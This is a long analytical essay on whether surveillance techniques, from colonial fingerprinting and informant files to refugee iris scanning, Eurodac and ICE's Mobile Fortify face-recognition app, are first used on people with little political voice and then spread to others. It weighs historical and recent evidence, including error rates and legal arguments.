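The Church Committee's history supports Kramer on this point. The League began with encouragement from the Justice Department, and Van Deman used it afterwards. He also recruited private detectives from mining and railway companies. American companies had been paying detectives to infiltrate unions since the 1870s, long before the occupation of Manila. Van Deman's experience in the Philippines can explain how he knew how to run an intelligence service, but it explains much less about why so many Americans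 were ready to inform on each other in 1917.

The surveillance also shrank at times. In August 1917 the Attorney General complained that military agents were investigating and arresting civilians, and in 1918 the Secretary of War sent Van Deman overseas. Surveillance of civilians continued, but McCoy writes that Republicans abolished much of the wartime system in the 1920s. Congress imposed new limits in the 1970s, after the FBI and CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War.

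### Julian Go's comparison of cities

In *Policing Empires*, the University of Chicago sociologist Julian Go compares police in nineteenth-century London, New York and Savannah, Georgia, and then follows British and American policing to the present. According to Wilbur Miller's 2025 review, *Julian Go, Policing Empires*, Go looks for colonial influence in who ran the police, what weapons and tactics they used and how they saw the people they policed. He finds that police became more military when officials believed that a racial minority threatened order, and less so when that fear faded.

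The colonial link is clearest in London, where Robert Peel founded the city's police in 1829. He and his first two commissioners had all worked in Ireland. Savannah's police grew out of armed slave patrols, which had their roots in Britain's Caribbean colonies.

New York fits the pattern less well. In 1844, anti-immigrant politicians created a force with uniforms and rifles to control the Irish. Within a year, voters had removed those politicians from office, and the city had a police force without uniforms or weapons. Miller thinks local prejudice shaped New York's nineteenth-century police more than any colony did. The episode shows how quickly an election can undo a policy aimed at a minority, at least when enough other voters dislike it.

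By the early twentieth century, the United States had its own colonies and the link was more direct. August Vollmer, a police chief in California, had fought in the Philippines and told his officers to use "military science". An essay by Go on the history website Bunk connects this period with mounted police and pin mapping, or marking crimes on a map to see where they cluster.

But much of what Go studies is not surveillance. Harvard Kennedy School's *A discussion with Julian Go* (2025) lists pin mapping, snatch squads, mobile strike squads, tear gas and fingerprinting among the tactics he traces to the colonies. Fingerprinting identifies people and pin mapping keeps track of places, but the other three are ways of using force. His work is therefore good evidence that police forces borrow from empires, but weaker evidence that surveillance in particular spreads this way.

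### Did anything really come home?

Some scholars object to the idea of methods coming home because it implies that police at home were once peaceful. They point out, as Katzenstein (2023) recounts in *Laundering Militarization*, that police in the American South descended from slave patrols, that northern cities copied a London force that used tactics from occupied Ireland, and that the Texas Rangers massacred Mexicans and Native Americans to clear land for white settlers. Higate (2025) similarly argues, in a review of *Policing Empires*, that policing was warlike from the beginning.

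This is a strong argument against anyone who wants to return to an innocent past, but it matters less for a particular tool whose introduction can be dated. London's police may always have been warlike, but they did not have Henry's fingerprint filing system until he brought it from Bengal.

Katzenstein's own fieldwork includes another example. An American company adapted aerial cameras used in the Iraq war that could film a whole city at once, and in 2016 Baltimore's police used them over mostly Black neighbourhoods without telling the mayor or the city council. A military technology used abroad had come to be used by American police, starting with people who had less power than most Americans. Its use didn't spread much further. The city ended the programme in 2021, and a federal appeals court then held that using the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

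Other critics accept that methods travel but dislike the image of a boomerang, which goes out and comes straight back. Morefield, in *Beyond boomerang*, says the image fails to capture how forms of racist state power at home and abroad shape each other. Miller prefers "feedback", which Go also uses, because officials change a method at each stage.

Bertillon's system began in Paris, so anyone watching only the colonies for new methods would have missed its origin. Taihei Okada's review of *Policing America's Empire* traces it from Paris to the Philippines, where a constabulary officer named Rafael Crame used it on enemies of the colonial government. Some thirty years later, Van Deman used it in California against Japanese Americans he suspected of spying.

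War abroad doesn't always have this effect, either. Many American police officers served in the Second World War, and many veterans joined the police afterwards. Schrader finds in *Cops at War* that the war made policing more standardised and better coordinated across the country, but did not militarise it in today's sense. Soldiers in that war mostly fought other armies, so they may have learned less about controlling civilians.

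### Ankle monitors and welfare cards

Electronic ankle monitors began in the United States. In 1983, Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, ordered a man who had violated his probation to wear an ankle transmitter that showed whether he was at home. Jefferson attributes the later growth of monitoring to overcrowded prisons, which released people early with GPS bracelets.

By the end of the 1980s, courts in Indianapolis were also putting monitors on people awaiting trial, whom the law presumes innocent. US immigration authorities began using them on migrants in 2004. The monitors thus spread from people with convictions to people without any, as the spread claim predicts. But migrants have less political voice than the American citizens who wore the first monitors, so in terms of political voice, the change was the opposite of what the claim predicts.

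Rich people have worn ankle monitors too. Martha Stewart, the television presenter and businesswoman, wore one during her home confinement in 2005. She and many others would otherwise have been locked up, so the monitor meant less control over them. Hong Kong may have come closest of any government to tagging the general public when it used electronic wristbands in 2020 to enforce pandemic quarantine for arriving travellers. The wristbands were temporary and used different technology from ankle monitors.

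Welfare payment cards have spread even less beyond welfare claimants. The United States first tried them for food stamps in Reading, Pennsylvania, in 1984, and every state had them by 2004. The cards record where and when a claimant shops. Dorothy's caseworker was reading such records when Dorothy warned Virginia Eubanks that everyone else would be next.

Much of the middle class had already been leaving such records for decades. Banks were issuing credit cards by the late 1950s. A 1970 law made banks keep records that might help investigators, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect customers' bank records. Dorothy's situation differed because the office that paid her benefits could routinely look at her purchases without suspecting her of a crime, a practice that has not spread to people who live on their wages.

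Australia's cards restricted what claimants could buy as well as recording it. In 2008, the government introduced a card for people in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, who could spend part of their benefits only in approved shops. It extended the scheme to other claimants in the territory in 2010. In 2019, it extended a newer card to Bundaberg and Hervey Bay in Queensland, where most claimants were not Aboriginal. A new government abolished the newer card in 2023 but kept compulsory restrictions in the Northern Territory. The restrictions had spread from Aboriginal communities to other welfare claimants, but not to people outside the welfare system. Many of the people first placed under them were still under them after the newer card was abolished.

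### How long it took, and who came last

| Technique | First official use | Next group | Gap | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 1877, pensioners, people registering deeds and prisoners in Bengal | 1895, prisoners in London | 18 years | EU passport applicants from 2009, 132 years after the first use |
| Files and informants | From 1898, Filipinos under American occupation | 1917, immigrants and radical workers in the US | 19 years | Activists and some officials, but not everyone |
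| Ankle monitors | 1983, a man on probation in Albuquerque | Late 1980s, people awaiting trial | About 5 years | Not reached |
| US welfare cards | 1984, food stamp claimants in one city | 2004, claimants in every state | 20 years | Already had bank records |
| Australian welfare cards | 2008, Aboriginal communities | 2010, other claimants in the same territory | 2 years | Not reached |

The techniques spread fastest between groups that the same courts or welfare offices already controlled. They took nearly two decades to reach another country or agency, and only fingerprinting went on to cover whole populations. AI tools could spread faster, because a police force can add a million faces to a database without hiring anyone, while Henry's fingerprint bureau needed trained clerks and cabinets full of cards for every new group.

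These techniques came last, if at all, to citizens who had no dealings with the police, the immigration authorities or the welfare office. Governments usually reached these citizens through something they wanted, such as a passport. Britain helped to invent fingerprinting, but its passports still don't contain fingerprints, and the government scrapped a plan for a national fingerprint register in 2010. Almost 150 years after Herschel took fingerprints from pensioners in Hooghly, most Britons whom the police have never arrested have not given one to their own government.

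## What has been tried on refugees and migrants in Europe and in aid camps, and did it spread?

Afghan refugees began having their irises scanned in 2002, and asylum seekers in the European Union have had to give their fingerprints to a shared database since 2003. Both systems have had more than twenty years to spread to other groups, while newer tools, such as GPS tags in Britain and behaviour-analysing cameras in Greek camps, have had only a few.

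### Who looked into an iris camera first?

Writers on surveillance often use refugees as their example of iris scanning, but at least two other groups came before them.

The United Arab Emirates began a trial of iris scanning in 2001 because people it had expelled kept returning with new names and passports. Officials scanned the irises of people awaiting deportation, then compared arriving travellers with the stored scans. *IRIS System* (2020), a presentation by the country's identity authority, ICP, says the trial ran from June 2001 to December 2002 in three prisons and Abu Dhabi's airport. *Iris recognition and the challenge of homeland and border control security* (Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri, 2008) describes the first sites as police stations. The trial also included planning and installation, so scanning may have begun some months after June 2001.

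In October 2001, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport opened Privium, a scheme that let frequent flyers pass the border quickly by looking into a camera. Members paid between €99 and €119 a year, according to AviationPros' *Tech Bytes* (2005). By its tenth anniversary, Privium had 48,000 members, and Schiphol reported that most of them were business travellers.

UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, first scanned refugees' irises near Peshawar, Pakistan, at the end of September 2002. Its *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) called this the first field use of such technology "anywhere in the world", but Privium, an iris-scan border programme at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, had opened almost a year earlier.

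So iris scanning was not tried first on refugees. It may still have been tried first on people with little political voice, because the deportees scanned in the Emirates had at least as little say as refugees. Whether they were scanned before the business travellers depends on when in 2001 the Emirati police took their first scan.

The answer also depends on whether the tool is the iris camera or the search of a central database. Privium kept each member's iris data on the member's own encrypted smart card, as IBM describes, and the gate compared the member's eye with that card alone. The Emirati and UNHCR systems searched for each new eye among all the eyes on file. Business travellers were among the first people to use iris cameras, but they never faced a central database search.

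### From travel grants to a registration system

UNHCR began scanning the irises of Afghans going home from Pakistan because some were collecting its travel grant more than once. The grant was $5 to $30 a person, plus food and household goods. Everyone over 16 who registered at the Peshawar centre had to have an eye photographed, and anyone whose iris code was already on file got no second grant. UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002) reports that more than 1,500 scans on the first day caught two people.

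In the first year, UNHCR checked about 202,000 people and refused about 1,000. At the expected price of about $2 per person, the scans would have cost roughly $400,000, while refusing 1,000 people saved at most $30,000 in travel grants, plus the food and goods. The scanners saved money only if they discouraged many other people from trying.

They may have done, but UNHCR may also have overestimated the number of false claims. In October 2002 it described all 396,000 people it had turned away since March as false claimants. A year later it reported evidence of an earlier payment for only 22,000 of the 73,000 families it had turned away in 2002.

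UNHCR also reported that the system had "performed flawlessly", but mistakes would have been hard to find. The codes had no names attached, so a refugee whom the software mistook for someone else couldn't point to the other person's record. One aid worker in Peshawar said, "How can they argue now, the machine can't make a mistake."

Leaving out names protected privacy. UNHCR said in 2002 that it also prevented anyone from using the codes for anything except detecting repeat claims. That limit ended when fingerprints and iris scans became a standard part of refugees' registration records, which include names. According to Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, written by a UNHCR official, 79 country operations use them. Biometric Update's *UN biometrics program for refugees spreads through Africa and into Asia* reports 8.5 million registrations by early 2020.

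This is function creep, but some of it helped refugees. In Uganda, more than 600,000 refugees could legally get a SIM card because phone companies could check their identities against data that UNHCR and the government had collected. Uganda already required such checks for its own citizens, so here the practice spread from citizens to refugees.

The programme is now shrinking for lack of money. According to UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026), the agency helped register 1.9 million people in 2025, often with biometrics, down from 2.7 million the year before. Funding shortfalls cut its registration capacity by almost half and left it less able to check that its records were accurate.

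### Iris payments in Jordan

Bank customers in Jordan had iris scanning before it became part of refugees' daily lives there. Cairo Amman Bank introduced iris scans at its cash machines in April 2008, according to Zawya's *Jordanian bank live with biometric authentication at ATM* (2008). More than 30,000 customers had used the service by October 2010, when the bank announced a monthly draw with 20 cash prizes for regular users (Zawya, 2010).

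UNHCR enrolled 200 Syrian refugees in eye scanning in June 2012. It was already paying refugees through the bank, but only those living in Jordan qualified, and Syrians who travelled back and forth across the border were a particular problem. Somebody else could use an absent refugee's bank card, whereas the scan required the refugee to be there. UNHCR's *Biometric Cash Assistance* explains that the scan then became the standard way to collect the money. A small percentage of refugees, such as people with congenital eye diseases, kept their cards.

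By March 2015, about 23,000 Syrian families in Jordan were getting monthly cash through an iris scan system. UNHCR's representative in Jordan called the system "fraud proof" in *Iris scan system provides cash lifeline to Syrian refugees in Jordan* (2015). WFP USA's *WFP Introduces Iris Scan Technology To Provide Food Assistance To Syrian Refugees* describes how the system was extended to the supermarkets of Zaatari camp, where 76,000 refugees could buy food with a scan. By February 2018, it covered more than 2.3 million Syrian refugees in the region, according to IFC (2018), the World Bank's private investment arm.

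UNHCR's own monitoring found that 91 per cent of recipients were satisfied, but people who live on a payment may not want to criticise the organisation that provides it. Other people in Jordan had withdrawn money by iris scan before the refugees did, but refugees were probably the first who had to. The bank offered its customers prizes for using the scanner and let them keep using their cards, a choice most refugees did not have.

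The system later reached people who weren't refugees. By November 2025, 74 per cent of production workers at United Creations, a clothing manufacturer in Jordan, had begun using iris scans to collect their wages, according to Finextra's *Cairo Amman Bank deploys iris recognition to disburse payments to unbanked workers*. The wages went through the same bank as the refugee payments, and the technology came from the same company, IrisGuard.

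This is spread in the strict sense, thirteen years after the refugee pilot. But the tool had reached another group with little political voice, because Jordan's clothing factories rely heavily on migrant workers, many without bank accounts. These workers also benefit, because employers can more easily steal or delay wages when they pay in cash. IrisGuard claims a much wider reach in Biometric Update's *IrisGuard expands biometric humanitarian cash assistance in Jordan*, saying that more than two million people in Jordan, "especially migrant workers", get their salaries through a government app that uses its technology.

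The Emirati system spread in a more worrying direction, from expelled people to residents. In its early years, the police compared about 7,000 arriving travellers a day with their records of expelled people. They checked newcomers on work visas and visitors from certain countries whose citizens needed visas, so many Western tourists were not scanned. IrisGuard's *Border control eGates* now lists 2.3 million expelled people and 1.7 million residents in the databases at Abu Dhabi's airport.

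In May 2023, Jordan detained Khalaf al-Romaithi, an Emirati dissident, after an iris scan at Amman's airport. DW reports that he was travelling on a Turkish passport, but the scan identified him as a man sentenced to 15 years in prison in an Emirati mass trial of government critics. IrisGuard supplies airports in both countries, but that doesn't prove the two governments share a database. Still, the same technique caught a political opponent about 22 years after the Emirates began scanning deportees' irises to stop them from returning.

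### Eurodac after 23 years

EURODAC, the EU's asylum database, began operating on 15 January 2003 to help governments decide which country should handle a claim. Officials fingerprinted people aged 14 or over who applied for asylum or crossed the border irregularly. In 2025 the database produced more than 210,000 matches between asylum applications in different countries, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac annual statistics 2025*. At the end of that year it held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints.

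A new version of Eurodac took over on 12 June 2026. It added facial images, according to *New Eurodac enters operation*, an announcement by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database. *Managing migration through data* (Jacob, 2025) describes two other changes. The minimum age for fingerprinting fell from 14 to six, the same minimum UNHCR had set for iris scans in Pakistan in 2003. Governments now keep the records of people who crossed the border irregularly for five years instead of 18 months.

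The new rules also cover migrants living in the EU without permission, people rescued at sea, resettled refugees and people with temporary protection. Governments can use the database to identify people they want to deport, and they can send some of the data to other countries for that purpose.

This is function creep on a large scale, though the EU did it openly by passing a new law. The lower age might help officials protect children and trace their families. Jacob questions how reliable young children's biometrics are, because their faces and fingerprints change as they grow.

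Marchandon and Ismail (2026), in *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day*, report that a failure during an update affected several countries. An EU spokesperson called first-day glitches normal.

Police can search EURODAC when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, but they and Europol, the EU's police agency, made only 1,103 searches in 2025, less than 0.1 per cent of the system's traffic. EURODAC's new technical links to other EU databases may matter more. It now shares a search portal and a biometric matching service with them, and Monroy (2026), in *Roadmap for interoperability*, describes a plan running to 2030 that connects it with the databases of visa applicants and of people the police are looking for.

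In 23 years, EURODAC has expanded to cover more kinds of migrants and younger children, but it still stores no data on EU citizens. This is good evidence against the prediction that such systems eventually reach everyone.

The EU also collected the faces of other foreigners before those of asylum seekers. Its Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of tourists and business visitors from outside the EU, started on 12 October 2025, according to eu-LISA's *News and Events*. EURODAC added faces eight months later. Tourists and business visitors can't vote in the EU either, but they can take their holidays and business elsewhere, and their governments can complain on their behalf.

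Some air passengers can choose whether to use face recognition, but asylum seekers can't opt out of EURODAC. In a trial of boarding by face scan, Schiphol scanned only passengers who had registered at a kiosk, and it deleted their data after boarding. Monroy (2026) reports in *EU agrees on app for voluntary advance travel checks with facial recognition* that EU negotiators agreed on the app on 1 December 2026. Its use will be voluntary, and it has no launch date yet.

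### Cameras and fingerprint gates in Greek camps

The Greek migration ministry developed two systems for its camps on Lesvos, Chios, Samos, Leros and Kos. Centaur combines cameras and drones with software that analyses how people move and behave, and the ministry uses it to manage security in and around the camps. Hyperion controls the gates, where asylum seekers present a card and a fingerprint whenever they enter or leave.

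Camp employees and aid workers have to do the same, so Hyperion covered people with far more political voice from the start, though only at work. Fingerprint readers and security cameras were also common in ordinary workplaces long before Greece put them in these camps. Centaur's behaviour analysis is more likely to be a new tool.

Greece's data regulator, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, learned about Centaur at the end of 2021, and in February 2022 civil society groups asked it to investigate both systems. In April 2024 it fined the migration ministry €175,000 and gave it three months to comply with the law. The regulator's *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine* explains that the ministry had not cooperated properly and had assessed the privacy risks incompletely.

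EDRi's *Greek Ministry of Asylum and Migration face a record-breaking €175,000 fine*, from a network of digital rights groups, treats this as a major victory. But the regulator punished poor assessments and lack of cooperation, and did not rule that a camp may never have such systems. The fine is also small for a ministry, and a penalty of that size gives an agency little financial reason to avoid an objection, even one it expects to lose.

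Neither system is known to have been used outside the camps. But both are only about five years old, so their record is much weaker evidence about whether such tools spread than EURODAC's 23-year record.

### Tags and lie detectors that governments dropped

In summer 2022, Britain's Home Office began tracking asylum seekers with GPS ankle tags. The pilot covered up to 600 people who had arrived without permission and were on immigration bail, which let them live outside detention under certain conditions. Officials wanted to find out whether the tags helped them stay in contact with asylum seekers, made people less likely to disappear, and could replace detention.

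American offenders wore ankle tags decades before migrants did. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said the Home Office could not adequately explain why it needed to track migrants or show that it had considered less intrusive methods (ICO, 2024).

The ICO ruled that the pilot broke data protection law because the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive constant tracking was or told people clearly what it would do with their data. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, warned that a person's movements can reveal their religion, sexuality or health. Trendall (2024) reports in *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* that the Home Office rejected the finding.

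The ICO began asking questions in August 2022 but did not rule until March 2024, more than two months after the pilot had ended. The Home Office could still use the location data until it deleted or anonymised it, so the ruling came too late to help most of the people in the pilot. It does more for anyone the Home Office might want to tag next, because the ICO warned that it would act if the department tracked people on the same basis again. In this case, an objection on behalf of people with little say made it harder for the tool to spread.

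The €4.5 million iBorderCtrl project would have used its lie detector on business visitors as well as people fleeing a war. Officials hoped to automate part of the border check. *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018) describes how travellers were supposed to upload their passport, visa and proof of funds before leaving home and then answer a computer's questions. Visitors who needed no visa would have had less to prove.

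The project ran from 2016 to 2019. Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that human rights groups doubted the software could judge people's intentions, and secrecy made its error rate difficult to check. Patrick Breyer's *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research* describes a 2021 ruling that the EU could not keep all of the project's ethical and legal assessments secret.

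The scientists at Manchester Metropolitan University who developed the technology later sold it through their own company, according to Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector*. No border agency is known to have adopted it since the trial, though the EU's AI Act does not forbid it.

### Was Covid-19 tracking tested on refugees?

The title of The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Monitoring being pitched to fight Covid-19 was tested on refugees* (2020) makes the most direct claim that a tool spread from refugees to everyone. At the start of the pandemic, Italian companies were searching Instagram for people who broke the lockdown. Israel planned to use phone location data held by its security agency, and the British government asked phone companies for data on how crowds were moving.

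After large numbers of refugees reached Europe in 2015, companies and EU agencies tried to predict migration from sources including social media, phone records and satellite images. Pandemic projects later used similar sources, but the Bureau did not trace any product, database or contract from the migration projects to the pandemic ones.

Many of the migration projects barely got started. The European Space Agency paid for several feasibility studies, including Migration Radar, in which the technology company CGI combined satellite images with an analysis of moods on social media. The study produced a prototype, but CGI told the Bureau that it had done nothing further in the field. Vodafone offered a pilot, costing about €250,000, that would have grouped phone users around Italian asylum centres by nationality or by where they spent the night. An analyst at the EU's asylum agency noted that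 most of the sellers "oversell a bit", and the agency decided not to take part in any of these proposals.

The asylum agency did run one monitoring programme of its own. Its staff searched social media posts in Arabic, Pashto, Hausa and other languages for news about migration routes and offers from smugglers, and sent reports to border and police agencies. The EU's data protection regulator stopped the programme in November 2019 because it had no legal basis. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had offered up to €400,000 for a similar service but cancelled the tender early in 2020. Both the programme and the tender had ended before the Bureau published its article.

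The regulator objected partly because the searches affected "a vast number of social media users". Tools that watch only refugees don't face that objection. People with little political voice are easier to defend when a tool also watches many other people.

Organisations had used phone data to track disease before 2020. Sean McDonald, one of the experts the Bureau interviewed, had studied how they used phone records in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015. Another, Nathaniel Raymond of Yale, said such methods might be ethically safer in disaster zones outside European data protection law, where nothing else was available. If the migration and pandemic projects have a common origin, it is probably this kind of emergency work in poor countries. That would give some support to the claim that surveillance tools are tried first on people with little political voice, because people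 in a disaster can rarely object to how foreign organisations use their phone records. But governments planning for Covid-19 could have got the idea from the Ebola outbreak without hearing about Migration Radar.

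## Have US immigration enforcement tools spread to citizens and local police?

EURODAC still holds no data on EU citizens after 23 years, but American immigration agents were scanning citizens' faces within months of getting Mobile Fortify. Officials may have decided to use the tool on citizens, which would be planned extension. Or agents may have scanned citizens only because they were near the people the agents were looking for, in which case the scanning should fall when immigration enforcement does. Under planned extension it need not fall, because somebody has decided that the new group is worth watching for its own sake.

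### From the boarding gate to the street

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the country's border crossings, built the app's underlying system for air travellers. In 2015 it tested face verification on American citizens coming home through Dulles airport, near Washington. A year later it began photographing passengers as they boarded a flight from Atlanta to Tokyo. These trials led to the Traveler Verification Service. Before a flight leaves, the service gathers existing photographs of everyone on the passenger list, and a camera at the gate compares each face with those few hundred pictures. Citizens can decline and show a passport instead, and CBP's policy is to delete their photographs within 12 hours.

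Mobile Fortify connects an agent's phone to the same service. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates the app's privacy document to February 2025. ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, according to the *AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems. In an email, ICE instructed its deportation officers to use the app on people they couldn't identify.

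The agent photographs a person's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP, whose software comes from the Japanese company NEC. If the software finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips and search the department's fingerprint database, which holds more than 320 million identities, according to Reason. When there is a match, the agent sees the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* took these details from the app's user manuals.

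People lost two protections when the service moved from the airport to the street. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that ICE does not let people decline a scan and that the government keeps each photograph for 15 years, even if it shows a US citizen or produces no match.

This history fits the first-use claim badly, because the matching service started with air passengers. Police in San Diego were already using phones to search for strangers' faces by 2013, comparing them with booking photographs. Mobile Fortify is better evidence of function creep, because CBP gathered photographs to check travellers and ICE now searches them to find people to deport.

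### Citizens, observers and protesters

By late October 2025, 404 Media had found that ICE and CBP agents were scanning people in public places, which CBP confirmed. WIRED counted 100,000 uses by February 2026. Several attendees told 404 Media that an ICE official put the number above 200,000 at a border security conference a few months later. These figures count scans, and one person may have been scanned several times. The government has not said how many of the scans involved citizens.

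Some of them were bound to be citizens, since an agent who doesn't know who someone is usually doesn't know their citizenship either. The privacy document let agents collect information on anyone, whatever their status, including "associates" of the person they were looking for.

The biggest known use came during Operation Metro Surge, when the department sent thousands of agents to Minneapolis, St Paul and other parts of Minnesota. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents entering places they took to be immigrant spaces and recording citizens there, including people who had come to protest or to watch the agents. The article is advocacy and gives no count of citizens scanned, but it explains convincingly how relatives and neighbours came to be recorded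 while agents were searching for somebody else.

In Minnesota and Maine, people watching ICE at work told NPR that agents photographed their faces and number plates, and often already knew their names and where they lived. Agents had little reason to suspect that these people were in the country illegally. Some agents told observers that their pictures would go into a database of "domestic terrorists". The administration denies having a database of protesters.

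In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified that his department had identified people at protests outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in Newark, who had also protested in Oregon. Somebody must have compared records from the two protests, which isn't necessary for checking immigration status. The department may have been looking for people it suspected of crimes, which police without immigration powers also do at protests. Mullin didn't say which software it had used. But Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) found that agents had pulled images from the databases behind Mobile Fortify while detaining American protesters.

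Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) describes a lawsuit by three people who say that the Department of Homeland Security illegally recorded them as they watched immigration agents, then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes. These programmes, such as Global Entry, let vetted passengers pass the border faster. Like the frequent flyers who joined Privium in Amsterdam, their members are far from politically weak.

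The three have not yet proved that they lost their membership for watching ICE, but there is some evidence of how that could have happened. Records from a court case in Maine show that information ICE stores about a person can reach the system CBP uses to screen people at the border, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026).

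So the scanning of neighbours looks incidental, while the tracking of protesters looks deliberate.

### Why a good matcher still names the wrong person

Suppose that face recognition software confuses two strangers only once in a billion comparisons. If *f* is that error rate and *N* is the number of photographs searched, the chance that a stranger's face produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

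At a boarding gate with a bank of 300 photographs, a scan of someone who isn't in the bank has about a 3 in 10 million chance of matching somebody else. With a bank of 200 million, the chance is 18 per cent. If 50,000 of Mobile Fortify's first 200,000 scans were of people with no photograph in the bank, about 9,000 of those scans would have matched somebody else.

The error rate and the 50,000 are invented, and the formula treats every comparison as independent. If a person is in the bank, their own photograph will usually score higher than a stranger's. The danger is greatest for people the government has never photographed, such as a citizen who has never had a passport. Bloomberg's figure of 1.2 billion images would raise the chance from 18 to 70 per cent if each image showed a different person, but the government holds several pictures of many travellers, so the real increase would be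 smaller.

The best-documented mistake comes from a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony that agents scanned a detained woman's face and got two different names, both wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, lists the case as *Incident 1353*. Clare Garvie of New York University told NPR that ICE had detained other people after wrong matches. Nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate from such cases, because most people who are scanned never learn what the agent saw on the phone.

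How agents use a match matters as much as how often matches are wrong. ICE has told members of Congress that a result from the app is a "definitive" determination of immigration status and outweighs a birth certificate. But EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) points out that CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. If ICE follows its own rule, a citizen whom the software confuses with someone under a deportation order can't correct the mistake with a birth certificate, the document most Americans would use.

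ICE had little basis for this confidence. It said in the department's inventory that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the matching software itself. The same entry listed testing, staff training and a way to appeal as in progress, although agents had been using the app for months. Agencies were supposed to stop using any high-impact system like this one that hadn't met federal safety requirements by 3 April 2026. The department didn't publish its updated inventory until July, when it filled in most of the missing safeguards for its systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

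Gurmu and colleagues argue that the mistakes fall more heavily on Black migrants, because face recognition has historically been less accurate on darker skin. They cite the best-known research behind this argument, but it tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, which is a different task from identifying someone. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested identification directly. Many programs made more false matches on Black and East Asian faces, but some of the most accurate, including one from NEC, showed no detectable difference when searching a database. That is reassuring about good photographs, but less so about pictures taken on a street at night. Even if error rates are equal, people whom agents stop more often will be misidentified more often.

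### What local police were promised and what they got

In June 2026, 404 Media reported a plan to give a related app to local police who do immigration work for ICE under the 287(g) programme, named after the section of immigration law that allows it. At the time, 1,220 agencies in 32 states and two US territories belonged to the programme.

The local app gives officers less information than Mobile Fortify gives federal agents. An officer photographs a face, and the app returns either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a code for requesting more information from ICE. It otherwise works the same way. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the app also records the location of each scan, and officers need not tell people where their picture is going.

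It is much less clear whether any officer has used the app. An earlier version, Mobile Identify, appeared in Google's app store on 30 October 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*. It disappeared soon afterwards. In February, Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that opposes the app, could not tell which police departments were using it, if any.

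The document behind the June reports gives a launch date of 24 September 2025. NPR took this as a sign that police were already using the app, while 404 Media wrote that it was unclear when or whether police would get it. 404 Media's reading is safer, because ICE's privacy office approved the document a day after the supposed launch, and the document still described the project as in development.

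| | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify for ICE and CBP agents | In use since May 2025, with more than 200,000 scans |
| Mobile Identify for local police | Released in October 2025, then withdrawn; no confirmed use |
| ICE Task Force Module for local police | Planned for up to 1,220 agencies; no confirmed use |
| One search system for faces, fingerprints and irises across the department | Planned; may require converting old records |
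| Smart glasses for ICE agents | Planned |

Giving the app to local police would clearly be a planned extension, but only of who uses it, since officers would still be looking for people to deport. In practice, they would scan a different mix of people, because a sheriff's deputy meets drivers with broken tail lights and drunks outside bars, most of them citizens. The document acknowledges that officers may photograph citizens.

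Local police also had face recognition long before ICE had Mobile Fortify. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, has used it since 2001. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail because police in Maryland relied on a false match. According to the ACLU of Maryland, she was the fourteenth person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested this way. These police uses did not come from immigration enforcement. The plan would let local officers also search federal travel and visa records, and check immigration status in almost any encounter.

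### The legal argument

The department says its methods are constitutional and that it respects privacy while investigating crime. It describes Mobile Fortify as a way to confirm identities quickly when agents have little information and would otherwise have to search several systems. Speed may also make stops safer, because an agent who learns within seconds that a man is wanted for a violent crime can call for help. If the man turns out to be a citizen, the agent can let him go. Older case law also helps the government. In United States v. Dionisio (1973), the Supreme Court reasoned that people can't expect their faces to be a mystery to the world.

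The ACLU of Maine replies that taking a picture in public is different from turning it into a biometric identifier. It compares a face scan to a fingerprint and argues that officers should need at least reasonable suspicion of a crime before scanning someone's face. The Supreme Court moved somewhat in this direction in Carpenter v. United States (2018), when it required a warrant for long records of where a phone had been, even though anyone could have seen its owner on the street. But Carpenter concerned a record of someone's movements over days, and a single scan may not be similar enough. Sixty scans of the same protester, each stored with a place and date for 15 years, would be much closer to such a record.

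EPIC, a privacy organisation, and the groups that signed its letter say the app would be just as disturbing if it never made a mistake. If the worry is about political power, this is a better argument than the one about errors. More accurate matching would remove only the objection about errors, and it would help a government that wants to know who attended a protest.

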